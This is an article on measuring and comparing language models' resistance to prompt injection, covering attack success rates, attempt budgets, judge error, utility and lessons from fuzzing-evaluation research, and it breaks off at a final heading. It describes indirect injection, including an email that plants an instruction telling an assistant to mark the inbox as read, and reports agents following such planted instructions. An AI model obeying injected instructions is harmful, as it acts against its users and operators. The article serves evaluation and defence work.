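# How to compare AI models' resistance to prompt injection with sound statistics

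## Prompt injection, attack success rates and what a ranking of models claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants an instruction in material that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, hoping that the model will follow it against the wishes of its user or operator. Developers and security firms test a model's resistance by running many such attacks and counting how many succeed. The share that succeed is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is better. Comparing the ASRs of several models gives a ranking.

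Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives attack success rates of 2% for that model and 20% for a rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether Claude Opus 5 is the safer choice for a company depends on what the testers counted as a success, how many tries they gave the attacker, which attacks they ran, and whether the company will use the model in similar conditions.

### How an injection reaches an agent

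Agents, which are language models that use tools and take several steps to finish a task, are the systems most exposed to prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives a description of its role and tools, then a task from the user. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of text, in which only special markers separate the user's words from tool results. The architecture doesn't enforce this separation, so the model may follow instructions from either source.

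Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier. The message contains an instruction, placed between two paragraphs about delivery dates, for any assistant reading it to mark the rest of the inbox as read. The assistant has resisted the injection if it returns a summary and leaves the inbox alone. If it marks the other emails as read, the injection has succeeded, and the user may not notice for days.

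That is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived through content the agent fetched. In a direct injection, the person typing to the agent writes the instruction, for example to override the operator's rules. Jailbreaking is closely related, but the attacker, usually the user, wants the model to produce content that its developer prohibits.

Testers turn a story like the email one into a scenario, which is a test environment with a legitimate user task and an attacker goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Each of its scenarios fixed the user's task, where the attacker's text would go, the harmful action and the criteria for success. An attempt is one run of an agent on a scenario with one attack in place. The harness is the software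 that gives the model its prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. A safeguard is any protection outside the model, such as a classifier that screens tool results.

### Three ways to count the same attempts

The numbers below are invented. Two models each face four scenarios, with five attempts per scenario. The upper cells give the number of successful attacks.

| Scenario | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
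| Summarise an email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Review a code change | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Book a hotel | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Check a calendar | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| ASR | 6/20 = 30% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Scenario-level ASR | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| ASR@3 | 40% | 60% |

ASR pools all the attempts. Scenario-level ASR is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. ASR@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged here over the scenarios. To get ASR@3, take a scenario with one success in five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five attempts, and six of them include the successful one, so that scenario scores 60%. Model B has four such scenarios and therefore an ASR@3 of 60%. Model A has one scenario at 100%, one at 60% and two at zero, which average 40%. (Estimating ASR@k for a real model, beyond the attempts in the table, takes more care.)

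So B looks safer by ASR, and A looks safer by both other measures. Both readings are valid. Attackers can reliably exploit A only through email, so an operator who never gives it access to email would see little trouble. No attack works reliably on B, but an attacker who can keep trying eventually succeeds everywhere.

The ranking of real models can also depend on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. Anthropic ran a coding test of 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each, with injection-detecting safeguards on and extended thinking enabled. Attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.18% on Opus 5, but they succeeded at least once in 5 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Opus 5. That is about 7 successful attempts against 14, and a difference of one scenario, so neither ranking is very reliable.

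The risk rises with repeated attempts at widely varying rates. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. On the same attacks and scenarios, ASR@k can never exceed k times the single-attempt rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged per query, and also reports an 8.5% ASR within 15 attempts on an outside benchmark. Fifteen attempts at 0.21% could add up to 3.2% at most, so the two tests must also differ in their attacks or conditions. Hofer and colleagues give GPT-5 an ASR of about 5% and a success rate of 30% within four attempts. Four times 5% is 20%, so those two figures presumably measure different things.

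Comparisons that mix values of k can mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a jailbreaking study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method got 392 sampled responses per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the older method got a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

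The attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, see the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 tries, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

Then there is the question of who decides that an attempt succeeded. If a judge catches a share TPR of true successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, a model with a true rate α will on average show

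$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case where two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system. A similar problem may already affect agent tests. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 models on command-line tasks, once with a language model as judge and once with programmed checks for things like stolen files. The judge's rates were 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the programmed checks gave 11.4% and 8.6%.

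### What a ranking might be claiming

Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that a measured attack success rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about what the attacker can do, and the sampling, as well as on the model. Changing any of these other factors changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues make a comparison with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survived three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, and the trial has to support any claim that the new drug is better for other patients too.

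For prompt injection, "model X is more resistant than model Y" could mean at least four things, each about a different population:

1. X has the lower ASR on these attacks. The claim covers further runs of the same attacks on the same scenarios in the same harness.
2. X has the lower ASR on this kind of attack. It covers attacks and scenarios nobody ran, but which the same process could have produced, such as other planted emails by similarly skilled writers.
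3. X holds up better against an attacker who adapts. It covers new search runs, a search run being one complete, independent execution of an attacker that revises its attacks in response to the model until its attempt budget runs out.
4. X is safer in a deployed product with its safeguards on. It covers real use, with the product's own harness and whatever attackers turn up.

Evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for the next. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests of the three GPT-5.6 variants found ASRs of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most resistant by a small margin. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic found Luna the least resistant of the three by a wide margin, with an ASR of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with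 30.4% for Terra and a lower rate still for Sol. Both orderings may well be correct for the attacks each test used, but at most one can hold for indirect injection in general.

A model that resists injections in one context can fail in another. MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, has ASRs near 0% on established benchmarks, whose inputs are at most a few hundred tokens (word fragments) long. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hid simple injections in synthetic research papers of realistic length and asked the model for a peer review, and one standard attack succeeded every time. Success also depends on where the injection is placed. In *LivePI* (2026), another benchmark for agents, attacks by email succeeded between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time depending on the model, while injections in group chats worked against every model tested. An attack that succeeds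 equally often against every model exposes a real weakness but can't help rank them.

Two of Anthropic's models ranked differently in two of its tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which replays a fixed set of attacks, Anthropic measured an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. In its browser test, which uses attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system in order to test it), 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The tests differ in setting as well as in attacks, so adaptation alone can't explain the reversal. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model in any of the 129 browser scenarios. A buyer can conclude that the combination of model and safeguards held up in this test, but not which model is more resistant.

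The attack success rate against Opus 5 was also zero with the same safeguards, and The Decoder based its headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on that result. Without the safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded.

Attack results can also change with the harness, which matters for claims about deployment. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test harness and replayed them, with the same model and task, in two commercial coding tools. Only 22.4% still worked, and they warn that rankings may not hold from one harness to another. In the competition, participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers rarely can, and Dziemian and colleagues say that their absolute attack success rates should not be used to measure security in real deployments.

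### Why utility belongs beside the rate

An agent that does nothing has an ASR of 0%. So does one that crashes before it opens the email. For an indirect injection,

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{agent reads the planted text}) \times P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{agent reads it}),$$

and only the second factor is resistance in the sense a buyer cares about. An agent that reaches the text in half of its attempts and falls for it 20% of the time scores 10%. Another that always reaches it and falls for it 12% of the time scores 12%, and looks worse.

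*INFUSE* reports an attack success rate of 3.2% for Sonnet 4.6, but a cost limit had cut those runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues say the figure should not be read as robustness. Their results also put the old GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 16.8%, ahead of GPT-5, at 26.3%. But with no attack present, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 92.5%, so some of the older model's apparent resistance is probably an inability to do the tasks.

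The remedy is to report utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. Utility without an attack shows whether the agent works at all, and utility under attack shows how much legitimate work it still completes while resisting. Haiku 4.5 had a low ASR, but its completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would often have succeeded. Testers can also control exposure directly. Anthropic chose browser environments in which the agent always sees the attack, which removes exposure as a factor in the comparison.

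### Four threats to a comparison

Even if two models have similar utility and the testers counted the same thing for both, the difference in their ASRs can mislead. Reviews of fuzzing (software testing with randomly varied inputs) describe similar problems.

The attacks in a test may not adapt to the model being tested. A fixed attack, which is replayed unchanged, measures resistance only to that text. A transferred attack, which is developed against one model and then used on another, may miss the second model's weaknesses. A test's label doesn't always make clear which kind of attack it uses. Anthropic lists its coding test under adaptive attackers, but the attacking system had optimised itself against earlier models before moving to the new ones.

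Results also vary between runs. In one of Anthropic's computer-use tests without extended thinking, the ASR of Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the testers switched safeguards on. The difference was one more successful attack in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic calls it noise. An adaptive attacker adds more variation, because a second search run may find an attack that the first one missed.

A test is contaminated when a tested model has trained on its attacks or scenarios, or on output from the same attack generator. This is harder to see from outside. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red evaluations for its internal injection tests, including the one with the 99.79% result. The score may reflect real resistance, but it would be unfair to compare it with the score of another company's model that lacked that training.

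Finally, there may be too few independent scenarios. The computer-use test had 14, with 200 attempts at each, or 2,800 in total. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 15 times, all in the same scenario. The effective sample size for predicting how the model would do on a new scenario is therefore much closer to 14 than to 2,800. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 also seems to reflect differences between scenarios, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6%.

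## What reviews of fuzzing research found, and which lessons carry over

Fuzzing looks for bugs by running a program on many randomly varied inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts from one or more example files, known as seeds. It picks a file, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program does something new, such as executing code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps the changed file and may modify it further later. A fuzzer can test hundreds of millions of inputs in a day.

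A fuzzer builds later inputs from earlier ones, so a lucky change in the first hour can affect everything that follows. Two runs on the same program can end very differently, which makes a single run weak evidence. Adaptive prompt injection attackers work in a similar way. They try a text, look at how the agent responds, and build on whatever came closest to working. Security researchers have spent years studying how comparisons between fuzzers go wrong, and most of the same mistakes are possible when comparing models. The big difference is that the fuzzers being compared are attackers, whereas the models are targets.

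### Repeating the whole run

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't report the number of runs, which probably means there was only one. Of the 15 that reported multiple runs, 12 didn't report how much results varied between runs. The other three gave confidence intervals, but none of the 32 used a statistical test to compare fuzzers.

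To see whether this mattered, Klees and colleagues used more than 50,000 CPU-hours to compare AFL, the most common baseline in the papers, with AFLFast, a newer fuzzer built on it. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times on each of five programs, for 24 hours per run. On nm, a small tool for inspecting compiled code, the median number of crashing inputs found over 30 runs was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800, so anyone who had done only those two runs would have preferred AFL.

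Averages can mislead too. On the image converter gif2png, AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and AFL found 39, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 30 runs of each fuzzer, each lasting a day.

Practice has been slow to improve. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023. They found that 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. Significance testing doesn't help much with too few runs. With three runs of each fuzzer, the most popular test can never reach the usual 5% threshold, because it uses only the order of the results. If the two fuzzers were equally good, one fuzzer's three runs would all beat the other's by chance one time in ten.

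The number of runs needed to compare two fuzzers depends on how much their results vary from run to run and how much they differ in performance. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, derives an approximate formula for this number. If a fuzzer's results typically vary by 5% from run to run, distinguishing it from one that is 5% better takes about 27 runs of each, and distinguishing it from one that is 2% better takes about 145. FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, defaults to 20 runs.

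Zhang and colleagues also found nine FuzzBench experiments from spring 2021 that had compared identical versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. The fuzzers ranked in the same order in all nine experiments on only one program. In one case, a fuzzer came second in one experiment and ninth in another.

Some of the reversals are less serious than they seem because the fuzzers were practically tied. On the program curl, a fuzzer named Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it on 29 May, but their average scores over all nine experiments were 17,965 and 17,960. Ranking them at all was a mistake, and the same goes for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding test.

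Fixing the seed of the fuzzer's random number generator doesn't make the runs repeatable either. When Zhang and colleagues did this, small timing differences still changed which file the fuzzer picked next, and the runs soon diverged. On the database program sqlite3, the fastest run got through more than 13 times as many inputs as the slowest. Runs of an injection attacker with a fixed seed would probably be no more repeatable, since the model's replies vary and the attacker uses each reply to choose its next attack.

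### Where the search starts and when it stops

The 1,239 crashes that AFLFast found in nm came from runs that started with an empty file. When Klees and colleagues started from a small valid file instead, AFLFast found 24 crashes and AFL found 23, so AFLFast's large lead almost disappeared. The starting file made even more difference on the video program FFmpeg. A stripped-down version of AFL, which ignores what code an input reaches, found no crashes from an empty file. From a generated video, it found about 5,000, while the normal version found 102.

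Despite this, half of the 150 papers in the later review did not report which seeds they used. Schloegel and colleagues examined one case, a fuzzer named PolyFuzz. In the published files for one experiment, PolyFuzz had 58 seeds and a rival had 39. The larger set reached 814 points in the program's code before any fuzzing began, compared with 218 for the smaller set. PolyFuzz's developers replied that every fuzzer had received the same seeds in the original evaluation, but they hadn't kept those seeds, so nobody can check this.

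The stopping time can also determine which fuzzer wins. In tests on nm with three sampled files as seeds, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes after six hours and AFL had none. After 24 hours, AFL had a median of 14 and AFLFast had 8. Both differences were statistically significant. (The introduction to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reverses the order of the two fuzzers, but the detailed results and the graph both match these figures.) The counts are small, and several crashes may come from the same bug, so the example is better evidence of the danger of stopping early than of which fuzzer is better in the long run.

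For *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination. Rankings after one hour agreed only moderately with rankings after 23 hours, but rankings after 12 hours agreed with them very strongly.

There is no reason to expect a similar cut-off for attacks on language models. But Klees and colleagues' advice to plot performance over the whole run still applies, because the plot shows whether the curves cross and whether they were still rising at the end. For prompt injection, that means plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, instead of reporting it only at 1 or 15 attempts.

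### Crashes, bugs and claimed vulnerabilities

A fuzzer may trigger the same bug thousands of times with slightly different inputs. Many papers therefore counted "unique" crashes, using AFL's rule that two crashes are different if the program took a different route through its code. Klees and colleagues tested this rule on cxxfilt, a tool for decoding names in compiled C++ programs. They built 812 successive versions of cxxfilt and ran on each one 57,142 crashing inputs that the rule had counted as unique. If an input stopped causing a crash after a fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix had removed.

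Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. One bug caused 31,103 of them, and another caused only two. AFLFast had found far more unique crashes than AFL, but it found only slightly more bugs, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Grouping crashes more aggressively can merge different bugs. Another popular method treats crashes as the same if the last few function calls before them match. This reduced the total to 595 groups, still far more than nine, but about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one bug. A researcher who kept one crash per group could have discarded the only evidence of a rare bug.

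Similar inflation affects claims about new vulnerabilities. Many fuzzing papers advertise how many CVEs (public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities) they obtained. Schloegel and colleagues traced 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the remaining 26% were still confidential. An ignored report can be correct, particularly if the project is abandoned, so 43% is a lower bound on the share of real bugs.

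Six CVEs credited to the fuzzer MemLock referred to a single bug, which the maintainers never acknowledged. MemLock had also found many more unique crashes than AFL on three programs, but when Schloegel and colleagues worked out the underlying bugs, MemLock had found three and AFL four. Another paper, on the fuzzer SoFi, claimed seven vulnerabilities in the engines of current browsers. The browser developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

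The public competition described earlier recorded thousands of successful prompt injections, but the distinct weaknesses behind them are harder to count than the bugs in cxxfilt were. When a programmer fixes a bug, every input that depended on it stops crashing the program, which shows that those inputs share a cause. Nobody can fix one weakness in a language model without changing the rest of the model, so testers have to group attacks by judgement, for example by the trick they use.

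### When a proxy picks a different winner

Bugs are rare. Böhme and colleagues ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, and in seven of those programs no fuzzer found a bug. Researchers therefore often measure code coverage, which is how much of the program's code the inputs reached, because a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it never runs.

Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated, at 0.91 on average, where 1 is perfect. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the agreement between the rankings was only 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them.

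These results are compatible. The correlation is measured over the course of each fuzzer's runs, and coverage and bug counts can only rise as a run continues, so a good part of the 0.91 probably reflects the passage of time. A fuzzer that has covered more code than it had an hour ago has probably found more bugs too, but that is of limited help in choosing between two fuzzers.

Prompt injection tests use proxies too, such as a language model's judgment of whether an attack worked. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the judge model and the programmed checks ranked two Claude models in opposite orders.

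New metrics deserve particular suspicion when they come with a new tool. EcoFuzz's developers measured how many "paths" it discovered per input tried and found it well ahead of its rivals. Schloegel and colleagues measured ordinary coverage over time on three programs, and EcoFuzz did worse than its rivals in every comparison except one, which was roughly a tie. In another case, the measuring instrument inflated a tool's lead. FishFuzz covered 8.44% more code than AFL++ on one program when coverage was measured with FishFuzz's own modified copy of the program, but only 1.69% more with a standard copy.

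### How much depends on the choice of programs

AFLFast beat AFL convincingly on nm, objdump and cxxfilt, the three programs in which its inventors had found crashes. Klees and colleagues added FFmpeg and gif2png, which other papers had used, and found no significant difference on either. The typical paper in their review tested only seven real programs and gave no clear reason for choosing them.

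Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, studied which features of a benchmark affect the result. They found that with larger programs, or with seeds that already covered more of the code, AFL would move up the ranking and another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, down. Someone building a benchmark can therefore favor one competitor without meaning to.

*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simple check, which is to split a benchmark's programs at random into two halves, rank the fuzzers on each half, and measure how well the rankings agree. The study did this for up to 10,000 splits. The table shows the average agreement, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.

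| Benchmark | Ranked by coverage | Ranked by bugs |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzBench, 16 test programs | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Magma, 18 test programs with known bugs | 0.78 | 0.60 |

So a ranking by bugs on half of the FuzzBench programs was a weak predictor of the ranking on the other half. Rankings on two individual programs had an agreement of 0.07, close to none. The agreement of 0.37 between halves somewhat understates the consistency of the full benchmark, because each ranking used only half the programs. A standard statistical correction raises it to about 0.54 for all 16.

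This may explain part of the earlier disagreement between coverage and bugs. Böhme and colleagues had found that going beyond 20 runs hardly improved the agreement. If much of the noise comes from which programs are in the benchmark, more runs on the same programs can't remove it. On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half better than bugs on the first half did (0.63 against 0.37). On Magma, which was designed for comparing fuzzers by the bugs they find, the two did about equally well. But a measure can rank fuzzers the same way every time without measuring what matters.

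Successful attacks on the strongest language models are now rare too, and they cluster. In Anthropic's computer-use test, every success against Opus 5 with extended thinking came from a single scenario, so splitting the test by scenario into two halves would put all the successes in one half.

### Claims that shrank on a second look

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce claims from eight of the papers, and couldn't fully confirm the claims of any. They had picked papers whose evaluations caught their attention, so their results don't show how often claims in fuzzing research fail to reproduce.

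The FuzzJIT paper, which describes a tool for testing the engines that run JavaScript in browsers, reported 33% more coverage than a rival tool, Fuzzilli, on one engine. The reproduction found 2% less. The most likely explanation is that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli, although FuzzJIT's developers never replied to confirm this. A new model can likewise look better than a rival if its developer compares it with the rival's previous release.

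The fuzzer DARWIN had won an award for a method that learns which random changes to make. Its developers reported the best coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but in the reproduction it did best on 4 of 18. Schloegel and colleagues then replaced the learning with random choices and saw no significant difference, so the learning didn't seem to be responsible for any advantage DARWIN had over AFL. Anyone who tests models with an "adaptive" attacker could likewise compare it with a version that makes random changes and gets the same number of attempts. If the two succeed equally often, the test has shown the effect of repeated attempts but provides little evidence about the model's resistance to adaptation.

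Eight of the 150 papers divided computing resources unfairly. In four of these, the new fuzzer had extra preparation time that wasn't counted. Preparation is easy to overlook in prompt injection tests because it may have happened months earlier. For example, the attempt budget in Anthropic's coding test doesn't include the attacking system's earlier practice on older models. If the preparation used one of the models being compared, that model faces a better-prepared attacker than the others do.

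### The closest equivalents in prompt injection

| In fuzzing | In prompt injection | What testers can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Search run | Repeat the whole search against each model. Extra attempts within one search are no substitute. |
| Seed | Starting attack | Try several, describe them, and use the same ones for every model. |
| Timeout | Attempt budget | Show results as the budget grows. The 24-hour rule has no equivalent. |
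| Target programs | Scenarios | Use many varied scenarios, and check whether two random halves rank the models alike. |
| Crash deduplication | Attack deduplication | Report distinct weaknesses separately from successful attempts, and explain the grouping. |
| Code coverage | Proxy measures, such as a judge model's verdict | Check that the proxy ranks models in the same order as the harm they actually do. |

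The advice on repeated runs carries over most directly, but following it costs more than in fuzzing, where an extra run needs only a processor and a day. Each search run against a commercial model may involve thousands of paid queries, and comparing ten models takes ten times as many. Later sections cover what repeated searches have found and how to calculate the number needed.

### Ranking targets instead of attackers

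Fuzzing papers compare attackers by trying each one on a sample of programs, whereas a model ranking compares how well targets resist attack. The fuzzing results can also be used to compare the target programs, and they show why it matters whether attackers or targets are being ranked.

The median crash counts that Klees and colleagues report for AFL can be used to compare two of the programs it attacked, nm and FFmpeg, but the ranking depends on the starting file. Starting from an empty file, AFL found 448 crashes in nm and 382.5 in FFmpeg, so FFmpeg looks slightly sturdier. Starting from a small valid file, it found 23 in nm and 102 in FFmpeg, so nm looks much sturdier. AFLFast's results reverse in the same way. Only the starting file differed between the two cases, while the programs and the rest of the attack stayed the same.

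This shows that the choice of attack can affect which target does better, but it doesn't settle which program is safer, because crash counts are a poor guide to bugs. Thirty runs of AFL give a good estimate of how AFL performs, but no information about how a different fuzzer would. Similarly, repeating one attacker's search against two language models can show only that one model resists that attacker better. To claim that it is more resistant in general, testers need a varied sample of attackers as well as scenarios. The fuzzing guidelines don't include this requirement because fuzzing evaluations compare the attackers themselves.

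Prompt injection tests also have more sources of randomness than fuzzing. An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, so a single crash is good evidence of a bug. But an agent might follow a planted instruction once and ignore it the next four times. Testers therefore have to account for variation both in which attacks the attacker finds and in how the model responds to them. Re-running each successful attack helps separate the two.

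A failed search is also harder to interpret for a language model than for fuzzing. Magma contains 138 known bugs, so a fuzzer that finds ten has missed most of them. No such list exists for a language model, so an attack success rate of zero could mean that the model is very resistant or that the attacker was weak. Including an older model with known weaknesses in the test is one way to find out which.

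### Targets that learn and change

Klees and colleagues worried that fuzzer developers would tune their tools to a popular benchmark, and suggested replacing part of it regularly. In a model ranking, developers can also tune the target to the benchmark, by training the model on the benchmark's attacks.

Fixing a program in response to a benchmark would be less of a problem than training a model in response to one, because a good fix removes the bug for every input that triggers it, including inputs that no fuzzer has found yet. Training a model to resist particular attacks may also protect it against others, but this isn't guaranteed and can only be checked by testing it with new attacks. Regularly replacing part of the benchmark therefore matters even more for models than for fuzzers.

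Models can also change during or after a test. Fuzzing researchers can download an old version of a program and run it years later, which let Klees and colleagues try the same inputs on 812 versions of cxxfilt. Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. The developer can update the model or the safeguards around it, and can withdraw the old version. A second team might then get a different result even if neither team made a mistake.

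Testers can reduce this problem by recording the exact model version and date of every attempt and saving the full transcripts, which at least gives them a chance of noticing if a model changes halfway through. They should also alternate between models instead of finishing one before starting the next.

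## How much data a comparison of attack success rates needs

In its coding test, Anthropic made 8,000 attempts against each model. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 45 attempts (0.56%) succeeded against Opus 5 and 25 (0.31%) against Sonnet 5. The standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02, which means that if the models were equally resistant, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time.

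But Anthropic spread those attempts over only 40 scenarios. At least one attack succeeded in 13 scenarios for Opus 5 and in 7 for Sonnet 5. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.20 for this difference, so chance could easily explain it. The arithmetic in both tests is correct, but the first test wrongly treats the 8,000 attempts as separate pieces of evidence.

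### Three layers of chance

Testers choose some scenarios, an attacker finds one or more attacks for each, and the testers run each attack several times. Hofer and colleagues used 80 scenarios. They ran their attacker four times on each, from different random starting points, and tried every attack six times, for a total of 1,920 attempts.

Chance enters at each layer, through the choice of scenarios, the attacks that the search finds and the model's responses. With S scenarios, R search runs per scenario and K attempts per attack, the variance of the measured ASR is roughly

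$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{search}}}{SR} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{SRK}.$$

Extra attempts per attack shrink only the last term, extra search runs shrink the last two, and extra scenarios shrink all three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a two-layer version, in which a model answers questions and its chance of answering each one correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

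Miller advises against setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its replies) to zero to remove the last term. In one of his examples, doing so turns a model that is right some of the time on each question into one that is always right or always wrong on any given one, and the variance between questions triples. It also means testing the model at a setting its users may never choose.

The formula assumes a separate search for each scenario. Hofer and colleagues also tested "universal" attacks, where one search produces wording that is used in every scenario. All 1,920 attempts then come from four search runs, and an unlucky search affects all 80 scenarios, so the middle term shrinks only as R grows. Anthropic's coding test has the same weakness because its attacker had trained across all 40 scenarios together.

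The terms that belong in the calculation depend on the claim. If the claim is only about further runs of these attacks on these 40 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no error, and the p-value of 0.02 is about right. Opus 5 is probably slightly easier to attack than Sonnet 5 in those scenarios. But someone choosing a coding assistant will use it on other code, and for that purpose the choice of scenarios is usually the largest source of error.

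### Intervals, and what zero successes can prove

A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook interval for a measured rate p̂ from n independent observations is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

Miller recommends intervals of this kind, and they work well with thousands of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found the intervals too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If no attack succeeds, the formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model is invulnerable, even after only a handful of attacks.

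Prompt injection tests often have a few dozen scenarios and success rates near zero, so they fall where the textbook formula is weakest. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, which gives a range of 20% to 48%. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 7 of 40, which gives 9% to 32%.

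The exact (or Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly and tends to be wider than necessary. Its advantage is that with zero successes anyone can work it out by hand. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx 3/n.$$

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.3%, so the same attackers might still break up to 2.3% of similar scenarios if they had ten attempts at each. (Two-sided 95% intervals end at 2.8% by the exact method and 2.9% by Wilson's.) Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.23%, a tenth as large.

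Results from the same browser test without safeguards show that attempts within a scenario are not independent. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If those successes had been independent, they would have occurred in about 41 of the 129 scenarios, but they occurred in only 11. After one attempt fails in a scenario, the next is more likely to fail too, so it adds less information. With safeguards, the right upper bound on the success rate per attempt is therefore between 0.23% and 2.3%, and 2.3% holds however strongly successes cluster within scenarios.

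Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks, and the bound would still apply only to similar attackers and scenarios.

With the safeguards on, attackers succeeded once against Opus 4.8 and never against Opus 5, a difference that is not statistically significant. With the safeguards off, they succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5.

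### What 8,000 attempts are worth

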